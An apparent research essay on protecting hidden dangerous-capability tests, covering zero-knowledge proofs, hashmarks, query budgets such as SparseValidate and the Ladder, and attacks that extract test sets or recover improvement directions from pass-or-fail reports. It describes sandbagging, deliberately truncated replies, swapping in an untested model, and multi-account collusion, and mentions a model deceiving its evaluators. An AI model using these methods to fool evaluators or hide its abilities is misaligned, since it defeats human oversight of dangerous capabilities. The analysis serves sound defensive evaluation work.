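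Proving the answers to a 400-task multiple-choice test is now practical even for a very large model. FlashProve would take about six and a half hours on one GPU, at 58.8 seconds per answer. Solberg reports that it runs faster when handling 24 prompts together, which would cut the time to about an hour. If the tasks needed longer replies, Sable could prove 400 replies in about ten hours for $26, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents each.

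But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs, or 50 runs of the 400-task test, would expose a closed model. Other methods that need little computation also fail to keep the weights secret. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes checking a random sample of the computation, which takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the weights. Maverick, the system built by Merbaum and colleagues, requires the weights to be public.

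Results from tests of dangerous abilities are often harder to prove than answers to exam questions. A model may spend hours on one task, write far more than the 16,384 tokens in Sable's longest measured run, and use other software. South and colleagues note that proving a coding result privately would require proving that the generated code ran correctly, as well as proving every token. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that recent governance analyses describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical at the scale of the most advanced models. The new results weaken that judgement for short answers but do not overturn it for long tasks.

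### Hashmarks

Hiding only the answers takes much less computation. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions in plain text alongside a hash of each correct answer. Anyone can then hash their own answer and see whether it matches, without being able to read the correct answer from its hash.

Several experts write questions and send them to an auditor along with hashes of the answers. The auditor passes each expert's questions to the others, who send back hashes of their own answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. This lets the auditor check the quality of the test without seeing the answers.

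This works only for answers that are hard to guess and have a single correct spelling, such as the standard name of an obscure chemical. Hashing wouldn't hide a yes-or-no answer, since an attacker could hash both words. To slow down guessing, Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash, which he estimates takes about a minute on one processor core. Each hash also includes the question, so an attacker can't hash common answers once and reuse the results across the test.

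An honest developer could check one answer to each of 400 questions in under seven hours on a single core. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names could try them all on one question in about a week, or in ten minutes with 1,000 cores. Bricman acknowledges that a language model could shorten the search by trying the most likely names first.

A hashmark gives one bit per task, so a developer can see which of its answers are correct. The checks happen offline, so the auditor can't limit or count them. It also can't withdraw the test once people have copies.

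Bricman recognises that training a model to find the answers could be more dangerous than leaking them, because the model might then be able to answer other sensitive questions too. He argues that hashmarks prevent "granular reward shaping", training that rewards a model for getting gradually closer to the answer. A nearly correct chemical name produces a completely different hash, so the model gets no partial credit. Because the hash is slow, each attempt also takes a lot of computation.

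Pass-or-fail results give no partial credit, but developers now train models successfully on right-or-wrong rewards. They can also turn binary results into a finer measure by sampling many answers to the same question. If 3 out of 100 answers match before a change and 6 out of 100 match afterwards, the change may have helped. This method fails only if the model never finds the right answer. Bricman notes that a model with a low success rate on its first attempt may do much better over 100 attempts.

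The slow hash doesn't make this impractical either. A million checks would take about 17 hours on 1,000 cores and cost about $830, assuming a price of five cents per core-hour. The developer also has to hash each distinct answer only once. When one matches, the developer knows the correct answer and can mark all later attempts by comparing text.

Bricman's claim therefore holds for questions that a model never answers correctly, but not for those it sometimes answers correctly. A small test still gives some protection, because a model trained on 400 questions may memorise their answers without gaining much general ability. This protection would shrink as the auditor added questions.

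### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about one set of weights doesn't show which model the public is using. South and colleagues describe a company that tests a safe version of its model and then serves another version that performs better. They propose letting users challenge an answer they have received, which would require the company to prove that the tested weights could have produced it. This proof shows that the company has a suitable model, but not that it used that model for the original answer.

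The two versions can differ even if the developer is honest. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the software and the number of requests a machine handles together. Proofs need exact results, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on the MMLU exam benchmark. On the 400-task test, a 1.6-point difference would be about six tasks, enough to turn a pass into a fail.

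A developer could also submit the right model but make it perform badly, for example by training it to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. A proof would still confirm the low score. Bricman says that hashmarks can't ensure honesty, whether the deception comes from the developer or the model. Zero-knowledge proofs can stop a developer from lying about the output, but they don't show what the same model would have done with better prompts or tools.

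The design of the proof system can make this kind of cheating easier. A developer that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words could rerun the model until it fails. Sable prevents this by fixing the random choices in advance with a number the user supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check those choices and accepts a truncated reply as valid. A developer that wanted to fail a test could therefore stop the model before it reached the answer.

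Finally, cryptography, like an enclave, cannot stop the permitted output from revealing information. If the threshold were 400 out of 400, a pass would reveal the exact score, however well the protocol protected the inputs. Bricman describes a related problem with a possible future hashmark that would reveal only the number of correct answers. An attacker could change one answer and ask again, and a lower total would show that the old answer was right. The same attack works with a pass-or-fail result if the submission has exactly 200 correct answers, because making one of them wrong turns the pass into a fail.

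## Proofs about how many bits repeated reports reveal

A developer can learn only a limited amount from a series of reports, however the evaluator produces them, and finding that limit mostly involves counting.

### Counting the possible transcripts

A transcript is the full sequence of reports a developer has received from one hidden test set. If only N different transcripts are possible, the developer learns at most log₂ N bits from the one it gets. A single pass-or-fail report can produce only two transcripts, so it reveals at most one bit. If the probability of a pass is 2%, the report reveals only 0.14 bits on average.

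Suppose the developer receives 100 reports on the 400-task test. With no restrictions, any sequence of passes and fails could occur, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, or 100 bits.

Now suppose the evaluator retires the test set at the first pass. The developer sees a run of fails that ends with a pass on report 1, report 2 and so on up to report 100, or it sees 100 fails. There are only 101 such transcripts, or 6.7 bits. If the evaluator allows up to three passes, the number of transcripts is

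C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + C(100, 2) + C(100, 3) = 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 reports are passes. This comes to 17.3 bits. Exact scores would reveal far more, because each could take 401 values and 100 of them could carry up to 865 bits.

Stopping at the first pass works so well because it gives the developer almost no feedback to adapt to. Every report before the test ends is a fail, so a developer with no other information about the hidden tasks could have chosen all 100 submissions in advance.

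The rule suits a threshold that current models cannot reach. If most models already pass, the evaluator could instead retire the test set the first time a result differs from the one before. The developer would then see a run of passes or a run of fails, with at most one different result at the end. For 100 reports, this gives 200 possible transcripts, or 7.6 bits.

These figures all assume a fixed threshold. If the threshold can change, the halving search described earlier finds an unchanged model's exact score in nine reports. No method can guarantee the exact score in eight, because eight reports have only 256 possible transcripts, fewer than the number of possible scores. A budget of three passes does little to protect the score, because the developer can still find it in 14 reports by starting with high thresholds, so that most of the replies are fails.

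### From bits to misleading scores

A hidden score estimates what share of all tasks of a certain kind a model can solve, based on a sample of those tasks. This section calls the score misleading if it differs from the true share by at least 10 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often this happens by chance. If the evaluator draws *n* tasks independently and the developer chose the model without any information about them, the probability of an error of at least ε is no more than

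2e^(−2ε²*n*).

For 400 tasks and a 10-point error this is 2e⁻⁸, or 0.00067, about one in 1,500.

Once a developer has received reports, it has information about the tasks, so the inequality no longer applies directly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends it to this case with a short argument. If the developer uses any fixed method to turn earlier reports into its next model, each transcript leads to one model, so N possible transcripts give at most N candidates for the next submission. The list of candidates doesn't depend on which tasks the evaluator drew. Each candidate therefore has at most a 0.00067 chance of a misleading score, and the chance that at least one of them gets a misleading score is at most N times that. A transcript of *k* bits has at most 2^*k* possible values, so it raises the bound on the chance of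 a misleading result by a factor of at most 2^*k*.

If the developer has received 100 reports from an evaluator that stops at the first pass, the chance of a misleading score for its next model is at most 101 × 0.00067, or 0.068. With unrestricted reports, this upper limit is 0.69 after ten reports and exceeds 1 after eleven. From then on, the theorem provides no guarantee, because no probability can exceed 1.

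The evaluator can restore the guarantee by adding tasks. The last column of the table shows how many tasks the evaluator needs under this argument to keep the chance of a 10-point error below 5% after 100 reports.

| Rule | Most the developer can learn | Limit on the chance of a misleading score, with 400 tasks | Tasks needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | 6.7 bits | 6.8% | 416 |
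| Stop at the third pass | 17.3 bits | None | 786 |
| Unrestricted pass or fail | 100 bits | None | 3,651 |
| Exact scores | 865 bits | None | About 54,700 |

The figure for exact scores is so high partly because a longer test has more possible scores. The proof requires these numbers, but a test may need far fewer in practice. "None" in the table means that the proof gives no protection, though a developer's ordinary use of the test might still leave it sound. The calculation also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but hidden test sets for dangerous abilities are often small collections that experts wrote by hand, with several tasks on the same subject. In such a set, 400 related tasks can be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

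An evaluator setting a budget should count transcripts, and use average information (entropy) only to describe what a typical developer learns. The average is 0.14 bits per report, compared with one bit by the transcript count, but Dwork and colleagues warn against substituting it because a low average is compatible with a rare, large leak. If a faulty system exposes a key of 400 yes-or-no answers one time in a hundred, the average leak is only about four bits, but a lucky developer gets the whole key. By their formula, a source that leaks 0.14 bits on average could still raise the chance of a misleading score from 0.067% to 0.67%, whereas the transcript count limits that chance to 0.13% for a single pass-or-fail report.

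### SparseValidate and the query budget

Dwork and colleagues turned the counting argument into a procedure called SparseValidate, which closely resembles threshold-only reporting with a query budget. It lets data analysts check their conclusions by asking any yes-or-no question about a holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing. One of their examples is whether a model's accuracy on the holdout set reaches a chosen value, which is what a threshold-only report states.

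The procedure has two limits: *m* is the total number of questions it will answer, and *B* is the number of times it will answer "yes". Once the analyst uses up either, it stops answering. Suppose that a fixed question, chosen without seeing any data, would get a "yes" with probability at most β. Then a question chosen after *t* earlier answers gets a "yes" with probability at most

[C(*t*, 0) + C(*t*, 1) + … + C(*t*, *B*)] × β.

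The sum is again the number of possible transcripts, which is 166,751 for 100 earlier answers and a budget of three. In the 400-task example, the relevant "yes" is a false pass. A model that can really solve only 40% of such tasks passes the 50% threshold only if its hidden score is at least 10 points too high, and the formula limits how much a developer can raise the chance of this by studying earlier reports.

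The theorem applies to any kind of question, such as whether the model found a certain number of software flaws. It also holds however cunning the developer's strategy is.

For scores, Dwork and colleagues give a simple rule for setting the budget:

*B* ≤ ε²*n* / ln *m*.

If the evaluator follows the rule, the chance of an error of at least ε stays below 2e^(−ε²*n*), even for adaptive submissions. With 400 tasks, 100 reports and a 10-point error, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.87, so it doesn't allow even one pass. One pass would need 461 tasks and three would need 1,382. The 1,382 is higher than the 786 in the table because the rule rounds the transcript count up to *m*^*B* and, with that many tasks, limits the chance of a misleading score to about two in a million, far below 5%.

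Fails add much less to the number of tasks an evaluator needs than passes do, which matters for testing dangerous abilities. If at most one pass is allowed, going from 100 reports to 1,000 raises the number of possible transcripts only from 101 to 1,001, and about 115 more tasks offset the increase. An evaluator could therefore test every training snapshot for years, as long as it retires the test set when a model first passes. An evaluator that has to keep testing after that will need either a much larger test set or a supply of new ones.

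SparseValidate gives no score, even after a pass. Dwork and colleagues describe a version in which each "yes" also comes with one of a fixed set of values, such as the ten-point band that contains the score. With ten bands, each pass multiplies the number of possible transcripts by ten. Three passes in 100 reports could then reveal up to 27 bits instead of 17.

Random subsampling can also limit what each report reveals. Blanc (2023) proves in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answers stay representative under adaptive questioning if each one depends on a random subsample of the data and contains only a few bits. An evaluator could mark each submission on a fresh random choice of 50 of the 400 tasks and report a pass or fail. Individual reports would then be less reliable. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard deviation of the score would rise from 2.5 percentage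 points to about seven, and some models well below the threshold would pass.

### Thresholdout and the use of noise

SparseValidate works by revealing little information. Thresholdout, the other procedure in the same paper, adds random noise so that its output depends very little on any one task.

It relies on differential privacy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if swapping one item in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. Here ε measures privacy, not the error in a score. If swapping one hidden task for another barely changes the probability of any set of reports, a developer can hardly use the reports to tailor a model to a particular task.

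Thresholdout compares each model's average on data the analyst can see with its average on hidden data. In AI evaluation, the developer's own tests would take the place of the visible data. If the gap between the averages is below a threshold of, say, four percentage points, Thresholdout returns the visible average, so the developer learns only that its own figure is about right. If the gap is larger, Thresholdout returns the hidden average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold and to each comparison, which stops the developer from finding the exact threshold by making tiny changes.

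In return, the number of models the procedure can check may grow exponentially with the number of hidden tasks, as long as the number of large gaps grows more slowly than the square of the number of tasks. But the constants in the proof are very large. For 100 models, a limit of one large gap, a 10-point error and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 1.4 million hidden tasks. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and they used much less noise in their experiments.

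One of those experiments also shows how quickly yes-or-no checks can make a holdout set unreliable. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The labels were unrelated to the attributes, so no method could predict the labels of new examples with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, picked the 500 strongest in the training data and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was above 63%. The analyst had used the holdout set only to get a yes or no for each attribute, but that added up to 10,000 answers. When the analyst used Thresholdout to query the holdout set instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

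In a second run, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst found a good classifier despite Thresholdout. This is ideal for a data analyst, because Thresholdout blocks false discoveries and lets true ones through. But an evaluator that wants to withhold an optimisation signal would most like to block true discoveries about how to improve a model.

Thresholdout releases a noisy score whenever the two averages disagree, so it isn't a threshold-only report. An evaluator could make it one by reporting only "agrees" or "disagrees". Dwork and colleagues point out that SparseValidate could make this comparison. They also define a measure called approximate max-information, which covers both transcript counts and the simplest form of differential privacy. This measure adds up over a series of reports, so an evaluator could use budgets for some reports and noise for others and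 calculate a guarantee for the whole series.

### The Ladder

Competitions have a similar problem, because contestants submit many models and a public leaderboard shows how each one did on hidden data. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a leaderboard whose scores change only when a contestant improves substantially.

The Ladder keeps a record of a contestant's best score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a step size η. If a new submission beats the record by more than η, the leaderboard shows its rounded score, which becomes the new record. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old record. With a step of 10 points and a record of 20%, a submission that scores 29% changes nothing, while one that scores 34% moves the record to 30%.

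The Ladder is in effect a pass-or-fail test whose threshold rises each time someone passes. Nobody can use it for a binary search, because the threshold only rises and does so in large steps.

To prove that the hidden data stay reliable, Blum and Hardt draw a tree of every possible exchange between the contestant and the leaderboard. The root is the contestant's first submission. Each possible reply from the leaderboard is a branch leading to the submission the contestant would make next. Each point in the tree is a submitted model, so the more points the tree has, the more models the proof must cover.

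They then count the points by working out how many bits it takes to identify one. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and every improvement is at least η, so the record can change at most 1/η + 1 times. To find any point in the tree, it is enough to give its depth, the submissions at which the record changed and the new record each time. Everything else follows, because the leaderboard showed the old record on every other occasion. For *t* submissions this takes at most

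(1/η + 2) log₂(4*t*/η) bits.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model in the tree completes the proof.

With 10-point steps and 100 submissions, the formula gives 144 bits. This exceeds the 100-bit maximum for 100 unrestricted pass-or-fail reports, but only because the formula overestimates. Counting the possible sequences of records directly gives about 45 bits. The advantage is clearer over a long series. For 10,000 submissions, the formula gives 223 bits, compared with up to 10,000 for unrestricted pass-or-fail reports.

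The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. Its worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of hidden tasks, so a test set ten times larger makes the error about 2.2 times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved this to about 2.5 times by adding noise to the comparisons and the published scores. He also proved that no leaderboard can beat the cube-root rate if its published scores stay close to the hidden ones. If the contestants had fixed all their models in advance, a test set ten times larger would make the error about 3.2 times smaller.

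The Ladder reveals too much for a report on dangerous abilities. A developer whose model improved from 20% to 50% could receive a rounded score at each step, along with confirmation that its latest change had brought a large gain. A single fixed threshold at 50% wouldn't reveal any of the gains before the last step. But the Ladder might suit a regulator that wants to track a model as it approaches a danger threshold, as long as the developer doesn't see the records.

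### Several accounts and colluding developers

All these budgets depend on the evaluator knowing who is asking. Blum and Hardt note that keeping a separate record for each contestant works only if nobody uses several accounts.

Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes what happens when contestants use multiple accounts. For a given level of accuracy, the number of hidden tasks that the proof requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a contestant opens a new account for every submission, they get a score every time, and the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

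An attacker with two accounts can get a perfect score on a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks. In Zheng's attack, the attacker submits random yes-or-no answers from one account, then changes one answer and submits that version from the other. The ranks show which version is better, so the attacker keeps it and repeats the process with the next answer. A test with 400 yes-or-no questions takes about 400 submissions. Each account's score serves as a threshold for the other, and the attacker can move that threshold by submitting new answers.

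The same thing could happen with threshold-only reports. Suppose two developers share their results, and each can receive up to 100 reports, stopping at its first pass. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible combined transcripts, which is too many for the guarantee to hold with 400 tasks. The evaluator would need 646 tasks to keep the limit at 5%. With five developers, it would need 1,339 tasks, and the combined transcript could carry 33 bits.

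Developers can also share transcripts openly. Under the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose, every participating developer learns when any participant's model is found to be dangerous, so the developers share part of their transcripts by design.

The evaluator can fix this by setting one budget for each test set instead of one for each developer. If five developers may submit 500 models between them and the evaluator retires the test set after the first pass by anyone, there are only 501 possible transcripts. With 400 tasks, the limit on the chance of a misleading score is then 34%, which is high but no longer meaningless, and using 496 tasks would bring it back to 5%. The drawback is that one developer's pass ends testing for everyone else until the evaluator has a new test set. A rival could submit a strong model early to use up the budget.

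### What happens when the evaluator answers everything

The guarantees so far depend on an evaluator that refuses to answer after a certain point or answers only some questions. Researchers have also studied whether a cleverer evaluator could keep answering every question accurately.

If an analyst fixes all its questions in advance, the number of accurate answers can be exponential in the sample size. The limit is much lower for adaptive questions, which the analyst chooses after seeing earlier answers. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for much more than *n*³ adaptive questions about a sample of *n* items. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to the order of *n*². Efficient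 methods based on differential privacy can answer nearly that many, so the limit is close to exact. For *n* = 400, *n*² is 160,000, though the proof multiplies this by a large constant.

Both proofs use an attack that identifies the hidden sample. In AI evaluation, the attack would work only if the evaluator had secretly drawn its 400 tasks from a large pool that the developer knows. Steinke and Ullman use a pool 2,000 times the size of the sample, which here would be 800,000 tasks.

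The developer programs each submission to solve some tasks in the pool and fail others, following a fingerprinting code. Cryptographers invented these codes so that a film distributor could give every customer a slightly different copy and trace a pirated version to its source, even if several customers had mixed their copies. Here, each task has its own pattern of right and wrong answers across the submissions. Only the 400 hidden tasks affect the result, so over time the reports match their patterns better than those of the other tasks. When the developer is confident it has found a hidden task, it leaves that task out of later submissions and looks for the next.

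Once the developer has found nearly all the hidden tasks, it can build a model that solves only those tasks. This model would score close to 100% on the test but solve only about 0.05% of the pool.

Withholding the score does not prevent this. Steinke and Ullman round every answer to plus or minus one before using it, so a pass-or-fail result with the threshold in the middle would work just as well. But each pass-or-fail report reveals at most one bit, which limits how quickly an attack can succeed. There are about 2^4,958 ways to choose 400 tasks from 800,000, so no attack could reliably identify all 400 in fewer than about 5,000 reports.

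The proofs use encryption to stop the evaluator from working out how a submission would do on tasks outside its sample. Hardt and Ullman show that the attack works without any cryptographic assumption if the evaluator uses only the model's results on its hidden tasks.

In the original proofs, the attacker chooses the population that the sample comes from. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) objects that someone who knows the population completely would have little reason to ask questions about it. The paper then shows that the difficulty remains when the attacker lacks this knowledge, provided that public-key cryptography is secure.

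More recent work has also clarified what is possible with unlimited computing power. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, consider answers that must be accurate for both the sample and the population. For *Q* adaptive questions, a pool of *X* possible items and an error of α, the sample must grow roughly in line with

√(log *X*) × log *Q* / α³.

This nearly matches the best known methods. Halving the error requires about eight times as many tasks, while squaring the number of questions only doubles the number of tasks needed. The attack also needs few rounds of adaptation, on the order of log *X*, or about 20 for a pool of 800,000 if constants are ignored. An evaluator therefore can't rely on releasing results in a few large batches for protection, since each batch may contain many questions.

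These attacks give most evaluators a reason to set a budget, but they aren't an immediate danger. A developer can't list the candidate tasks if experts wrote them in secret. It would also have to submit thousands of specially programmed models, and an evaluator would probably notice if it inspects the code or charges for each run. The attack is more plausible if the evaluator draws its hidden tasks from a published collection and runs the tests automatically. An evaluator that stops at the first pass would end the attack almost at once, because the attacker needs a long mixture of passes and fails.

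### Bits of information and their value

These proofs set an upper limit on how much a developer can learn about which tasks are in the hidden test set, but not on how useful that information is for building a better model.

When the evaluator stops at the first pass, a developer can get 6.7 bits from 100 reports, enough to identify which submission first reached the threshold. If the submissions were 100 different training recipes, the developer has found one that works, which may be all it wanted to know.

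A single bit can also settle an expensive decision, as in the earlier example of the chemistry papers. The developer could submit a small model trained without the batch of papers, which fails, and then an otherwise identical model trained with them, which passes. This transcript fits within the strictest budget above, yet the second report alone may be enough for the developer to spend millions of dollars on more papers.

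The developer could still be wrong, since a model near the threshold can pass by luck. A larger hidden test set reduces that risk, which is why the proofs repeatedly require more tasks. But a larger set helps the developer as much as the regulator, because it makes a pass stronger evidence both that the model has a dangerous ability and that the papers worked. The evaluator can avoid this only by controlling who receives the report or which models a developer may submit.

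## Mathematics of recovering a direction of improvement from pass or fail

Bits help a developer improve a model only if they indicate which way to change it, no matter how many there are. The clearest method for getting a direction from yes-or-no answers comes from research on fooling image classifiers.

### The one-bit gradient estimate

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that tries to change an image so slightly that a person would not notice but a classifier would mislabel it. The attacker sees only the label, never the classifier's confidence. If an image lies on the border between two labels, small changes to its pixels push it to one side or the other, and the attacker can use the resulting labels to work out which way the border faces.

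The same method could work on a threshold-only test. Let *x* be a list of *d* numbers that describe a model, either its weights or its design choices, and let *S*(*x*) be its hidden score minus the threshold. The developer starts with a model exactly on the threshold, so *S*(*x*) = 0. It makes *B* random changes *u*₁, …, *u*_B, all of the same small size δ, and submits each changed model. If φ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, the estimate of the gradient is

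(φ₁*u*₁ + φ₂*u*₂ + … + φ_B *u*_B) / *B*.

The developer adds the changes that passed and subtracts the ones that failed. Suppose it tries four changes of equal size, and the model passes with more chemistry data or shorter training but fails with less chemistry data or longer training. The sum points equally towards more chemistry data and shorter training.

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that this average points the right way. It measures accuracy by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

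1 − 9*L*²δ²*d*² / (8*G*²),

where *G* is the steepness of the score at *x* and *L* limits how fast the gradient changes from place to place. As the changes get smaller, the cosine approaches 1.

The proof divides the possible changes into three groups. Changes that point clearly uphill always pass, and changes that point clearly downhill always fail. The third group is a thin band of nearly sideways changes, which could pass or fail depending on the curvature of the score. Within the uphill group, every sideways movement has an equally likely opposite, so the sideways movements cancel and leave only the gradient. The downhill group gives the same direction once the minus signs reverse it. Only the thin band can cause an error, and it gets thinner as δ shrinks.

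### Why the model has to be near the threshold

If the starting model is far below the threshold, every changed model fails. The estimate is then the negative of the average of the random changes, which is another random direction.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright give an upper bound of (2/*c*)e^(−*c*²/2) on the share of random changes that cross the border. Here *c* is roughly the distance to the border, measured in standard deviations of the changes' effect on the score. Suppose the changes typically move the score by five tasks, and the starting model solves 160 of the 400 tasks but needs 200 to pass. Then *c* is 8, and fewer than one change in 300 trillion would pass, leaving aside chance variation between runs.

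A model somewhat closer to the threshold gives a weak signal. The paper's recommended correction for uneven results, subtracting the average outcome from each φ before adding, makes the best use of that signal. If every report is the same, the corrected estimate is zero. If the effects of the changes are normally distributed, recovering the direction takes about five times as many reports for a model two standard deviations below the threshold as for a model on it, and about 1,100 times as many for a model four standard deviations below.

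The image attacker finds the border by binary search, mixing the original image with one that already has the wanted label and repeatedly halving the range of mixtures. A developer with one failing model and one passing model could likewise try averaging their weights in different proportions, and ten reports would narrow the proportion to within about a thousandth. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, use the same gradient estimate and also adjust the size of the changes until about half fall on each side. Both methods need at least one example on the far side of the border. A developer whose models have all failed doesn't have one, so a high threshold helps protect against this kind of search.

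A fixed threshold also stops being informative once the model has improved well past it, because the model then passes whatever small change the developer makes. The image attacker avoids this problem because it only wants to move along the border towards the original image, whereas a developer wants to keep improving the model. The developer could get around this by handicapping the model. If it solves 300 tasks, making it leave a third of them blank at random brings its score back to about 200, near the threshold, where small changes can affect the result again. An evaluator that reviews the code might notice the blanks.

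A strict limit on queries stops the method early. A model on the threshold passes about half the time, so an evaluator that retires the test set at the first pass would end the search after two reports on average. Chen and his co-authors suggest another defence for classifiers, which is to add an "unknown" label for images near the decision boundary. An evaluator could similarly report borderline scores as "unclear", but that would give the developer two thresholds to probe.

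### How many reports a direction takes

Theorem 2 describes the average over endlessly many reports. A short calculation estimates what a limited number can do.

Let each random change have *d* independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, and split it into the part along the true gradient and the part at right angles to it. The report reveals the sign of the first part, so after the developer applies the plus or minus sign, that part always points uphill. Its average length is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and over *B* noiseless reports these parts add up to *B*√(2/π). The sideways parts point in random directions and mostly cancel, which leaves a total length of about √(*Bd*). The cosine is the uphill length divided by the length of the whole sum:

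cosine ≈ *B*√(2/π) / √(2*B*²/π + *Bd*) = 1 / √(1 + π*d*/2*B*).

For ten design choices and 100 reports, this gives 0.93. For a billion weights and 100 reports, it gives 0.00025.

| Numbers the developer can change | 100 reports | 1,000 reports | 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 billion | 0.00025 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |

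A small step in the estimated direction raises the score by the gain from an equal step along the true gradient, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With a billion weights and 100 reports, the developer gets one four-thousandth of that gain. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 520 million reports, and those would cover only one step of a training process that usually takes thousands.

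In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove a closely related formula for image attacks. For 100 queries about an image made of 150,528 numbers, they calculate a cosine of about 0.02, the same figure the formula above gives.

A cleverer method could not do much better with a billion weights, because of a limit that comes from counting. Picture every possible direction as a point on a sphere in *d* dimensions. A guess is good enough if the true direction lies within a certain angle of it, which is a cap on the sphere. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, state the exact formula for the share of the sphere that a cap covers. For a cosine of *c* and a large *d*, the share is roughly (1 − *c*²)^(*d*/2). A developer with *k* bits can distinguish at most 2^*k* guesses, and their caps must cover the whole sphere, so it needs at least about

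(*d*/2) log₂(1 / (1 − *c*²)) bits.

For a model with a billion weights, finding a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction of improvement takes at least 208 million bits, and each pass-or-fail report supplies at most one bit. With 100 reports, even the best possible method could reach a cosine of at most about 0.0004. When the cosine is small, simple averaging needs about 2.2 times the minimum number of reports.

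With ten design choices, simple averaging leaves more room for improvement. It uses 100 reports to reach a cosine of 0.93, which requires only about 14 bits by this formula. A developer who picks each change based on earlier reports might need far fewer. The main obstacle in this case is the cost of training a new model for every report.

### Sparsity and good guesses

The billion-weight figures assume that the developer has no idea which direction is best. The developer usually has some idea, and any such knowledge lowers the effective *d*.

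A few large components may dominate the gradient, in which case Cai and colleagues call it compressible. Their method searches for the direction that best agrees with all the answers while having most of its length in about *s* components, rather than taking the plain average. The number of answers it needs grows with *s* log(2*d*/*s*), where *d* is the number of weights. If *s* is 10, going from a million weights to a billion raises this quantity from about 120 to about 190. The number of answers needed would be larger, because the full formula also includes a constant and a term for the accuracy wanted.

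Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, adapted the idea to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each step they tried 1,600 or 1,800 random changes to the model's output layer. For each change they kept one bit, which recorded whether it made preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Over 100 steps, this produced at least 160,000 bits. They calculated every bit from their own training data, so nobody could limit how many they obtained, and the bits were not affected by random variation in scores on a 400-task test.

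A developer can also restrict the search to a promising set of directions. Li and colleagues did this for images by collecting gradients from five public classifiers and searching only among the combinations that explained most of them. The expected cosine for the smaller number of dimensions is then multiplied by the share of the true gradient's length that lies within the set. In one of their examples, the set had a sixteenth of the original dimensions and contained half of the gradient's length. They report a resulting cosine of about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04, which is still twice the original 0.02.

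An AI developer could calculate the gradient on each of ten in-house tests and use hidden reports only to decide how to mix those ten directions, which would reduce the effective *d* from a billion to ten. If the mixes capture half of the true gradient, 100 reports would give a cosine of about 0.47 instead of 0.00025.

Recent work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, suggests that some improvements need very few dimensions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an add-on with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the original model could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks. For a billion-parameter model, that is still millions of dimensions, too many to recover a direction from a few hundred pass-or-fail reports. But in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues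 trained an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing only 13 numbers.

For 13 dimensions, the formula gives a cosine of 0.91 after 100 reports. Those 13 numbers take up only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so 208 unrestricted pass-or-fail reports could in principle specify the entire improvement. Finding it from such reports would be much harder than it was for Morris and colleagues, who had rewards for individual answers and no distant threshold to cross. They also found that training on example solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the result. So 26 bytes may be enough mainly to draw out an ability the model already has, and seem unlikely to teach it laboratory knowledge it lacks.

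### Optimising by comparison, with and without noise

A longer line of research studies how quickly someone can find the best setting if they can only learn which of two settings is better. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved some of the first limits on this speed when the answers are noisy. They consider problems with a single best point, where results get steadily worse in every direction away from it. Training an AI model isn't usually this simple, but a method that struggles on easy problems is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

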